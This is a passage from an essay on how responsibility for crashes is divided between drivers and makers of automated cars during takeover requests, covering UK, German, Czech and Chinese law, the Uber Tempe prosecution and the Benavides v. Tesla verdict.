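A Level 3 driver given ten seconds to take over is better off than Elish's description suggests, because the car stops by itself if she does nothing. She is most exposed to blame just after she takes the wheel, when she has control but may not know about a motorcycle beside her. A Level 2 driver fits Elish's description much better, because she has to answer for everything the car does, including mistakes it gives no warning of.

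The idea is a limited guide to individual cases, because a driver who ignores repeated warnings so that he can use his phone has partly caused his own lack of control. It is more useful to designers, who can ask whether they are giving a person a duty that people usually fail to perform.

### Meaningful human control in ten seconds

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter test of "meaningful human control", which campaigners and diplomats had been demanding over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. The test has two conditions, and the philosophers also applied it to automated cars.

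The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts around it. A car that slows down near children because people have good reason to want that meets this condition, even if nobody is holding the wheel. The second, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for that behaviour.

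During the ten seconds, tracking depends mostly on the car, which is still driving. If it has detected the road conditions correctly, it can keep its distance or slow down while the driver puts her book away. Once she has taken over, the car responds to her reasons, but she may have formed them after looking at the road for only two seconds. The handover can therefore weaken tracking at the moment it gives her direct control.

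Under tracing, the manufacturer should answer for how the car drives and for whether ten seconds is enough for the driver to take over, and the driver should answer for staying available. The driver knows that she must respond to a takeover request, so she can fairly be held responsible for falling asleep or ignoring it. She probably does not know which hazards the sensors tend to miss. Many owners in the IIHS survey were wrong even about whether their car kept steering after they had adjusted the wheel. The engineers know far more, including that some drivers will take much longer than average to respond.

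A steering wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for control in this sense. This fits the view that agreed rules could replace an override, since a car without manual controls could still follow people's reasons and have a company that answers for it. But the conditions are matters of degree and the philosophers set no threshold, so a company could train an employee, have her sign a statement that she understands the system, and claim that the system's behaviour traces back to her.

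### What the law requires of a driver

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat of a suitable self-driving car the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she is immune from prosecution for how it drives, so she cannot be convicted of speeding or dangerous driving. She must still be fit and licensed to drive. A company must take responsibility for each authorised system, and regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the immunity did not yet protect anyone in December 2026.

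If the user-in-charge does not respond to a takeover request, her immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. The car must be able to handle this safely, but in principle she could be held responsible for how it drives while it comes to a stop. She would have a strong defence if she had fallen ill, but not if she had fallen asleep.

Compensation is separate from blame. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays the victims of a crash caused by a car driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured motorcyclist does not have to prove that the software was defective.

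In Germany, too, the victim is paid first. The keeper of a car, usually its owner, is liable for the harm it does even if not at fault, and must be insured for this. For crashes during automated driving, parliament doubled the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries to €10 million. The driver is also liable unless she can show she was not at fault. A driver who was properly using a Level 3 system and had no reason to intervene should be able to show that.

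Since 2017 the German Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn away from the road while an automated driving system is on. They must take over without delay when the system prompts them to, so a driver who ignores a prompt is at fault. They must also take over unprompted if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended. A burst tyre would probably count. It is less clear whether flashing lights half a kilometre ahead are obvious to a driver who is allowed to read. Depending on how a court interprets "obvious", the duty could be almost meaningless or almost as strict as a Level 2 driver's.

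The Czech Republic has allowed Level 3 driving since 1 January 2026. According to the news site Cnews, if a driver meets all the conditions for using the system, its operator is responsible for a crash, not the driver. The operator is usually the carmaker or the software supplier. One condition is that the driver takes over within a few seconds when asked, so a driver who ignores a request loses this protection.

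China has moved in the same direction. Under rules adopted in June 2025, the carmaker is mainly liable while a Level 3 system is active, and the driver is liable only if she fails to respond to a takeover request, according to City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats*. A draft traffic law of August 2026 would also shift liability to the carmaker while Level 3 is active, for traffic violations as well as crashes, according to Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*. The final law would need to specify whether the system still counts as active in the seconds between a request and the driver's response.

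All four countries therefore protect the driver while the car drives itself and withdraw at least some of that protection if she ignores a request to take over. None of these rules fits the driver who responds in time but badly. If she had ignored the request, she would have broken her duty, but her car would have slowed to a stop and probably hurt nobody. Because she obeyed, she was driving when she hit the motorcyclist. A court could and should consider the situation the car left her in, but she starts in the weaker legal position.

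### What a recording can settle

In the motorcyclist's case, the car's log might show a takeover request, a pull on the wheel seven seconds later, and a collision a second and a half after that. This would establish that the car gave a warning, that the driver responded within the ten seconds, and that she was steering when the crash happened. Determining whether the car could have detected the lane closure earlier would also require the sensor data and someone able to interpret it.

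Some disputes are much easier to settle when the car keeps a log. Cnews reports that Czech police can check whether the car issued a takeover request, and that the driver has a good defence if it did not. German law requires the car to store the time and place of each change of control, takeover request and technical fault. The car's keeper must ensure that the data is passed to anyone who needs it for a claim. The car stores the data for six months, or for three years if it has been in a crash.

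In China, City News Service questions whether carmakers can be objective when they store and analyse the logs themselves. Gong Min, an analyst at the bank UBS, expects heated disputes about whether a car was within its operating conditions when it crashed. The answer can depend on how hard it was raining, which a log of button presses and warnings may not record.

Laws that base liability on takeover requests also give manufacturers a reason to issue them freely. If a car issued a request at the slightest uncertainty, its manufacturer could point to a logged request after almost any crash. Owners would dislike such a car, which limits this incentive. Regulators could limit it further by comparing how often each model issues unnecessary requests.

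### The prosecution of the Uber operator

American prosecutors had no such rules to apply after the crash in Tempe. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

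The case fits Elish's description in one respect, because only the operator was criminally charged, although the NTSB had criticised both her and Uber. Uber had designed the system to rely on her to act without an alert, and had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash. It settled with members of the victim's family soon afterwards, but no court decided how much of the blame was Uber's.

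Blaming the operator still had some basis, because an attentive person in her seat could probably have prevented the death. She had control in the ordinary sense, but Uber could have predicted that people would stop watching under those conditions. Criminal law is poorly suited to dividing responsibility between an operator who looks away and a company that relied on her to keep watching.

### Benavides v. Tesla

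A civil jury can divide responsibility. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

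McGee had done a lot wrong. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the speed limit was 45 mph and that he was pressing the accelerator. He was therefore overriding the car's speed control without looking at the road. He was also using Autopilot on a type of road where Tesla's instructions said not to use it.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made this misuse easy. Drivers could switch on Autopilot where it was not designed to work. When a driver ignored too many warnings, the car disabled Autopilot, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee's car had disabled Autopilot this way 23 times in the three months he owned it, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla,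 Inc*, adds that the system had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

Tesla's marketing counted against it too. The court's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", a line that closely illustrates Elish's argument. After telling customers that the human was a formality, Tesla could not easily argue to a jury that the human was the only safeguard that mattered.

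In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42 million, which implies total compensation of roughly $128 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

The verdict only partly supports the prediction that juries would be lenient with manufacturers. The jurors put most of the responsibility on the driver. The blame study's ratings convert to a share of about 54% for Hank when the car drives and he has an override, less than the two-thirds that this jury left to McGee and anyone else. But the jurors also punished Tesla heavily, whereas a jury in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash cleared the company after hearing that the driver had been drinking. Benavides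 Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot and could not override it, which may have made the jurors less forgiving.

The case also shows why it matters who holds the crash data. Tesla had said it could not find the data, but the plaintiffs' experts recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla (2025) later argued that evidence about the data had unfairly prejudiced the jury. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" conduct in the case.

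In the same motion, Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. It also argued that, if the company was liable, Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against it, which would reduce them to about $127 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida.

Business groups have backed Tesla, including in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no legal basis for punishing the company because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument confuses how much each party contributed to the crash with how badly each behaved. A company that contributed a third of the cause of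 a crash could still deserve punishment if it knew that drivers were misusing its product and did little about it. Whether Tesla's conduct was that bad is open to dispute.

In September, the plaintiffs told the 11th Circuit that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was again blaming McGee's recklessness. The court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026.

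The ruling could affect how carmakers design driver assistance. If the court accepts that a reckless driver is the sole cause of such a crash, manufacturers will have a strong defence whenever a Level 2 driver was not watching the road, and less reason to prevent such inattention. If it upholds the jury's division of responsibility, manufacturers will not have a complete defence just because the driver could have overridden the car.
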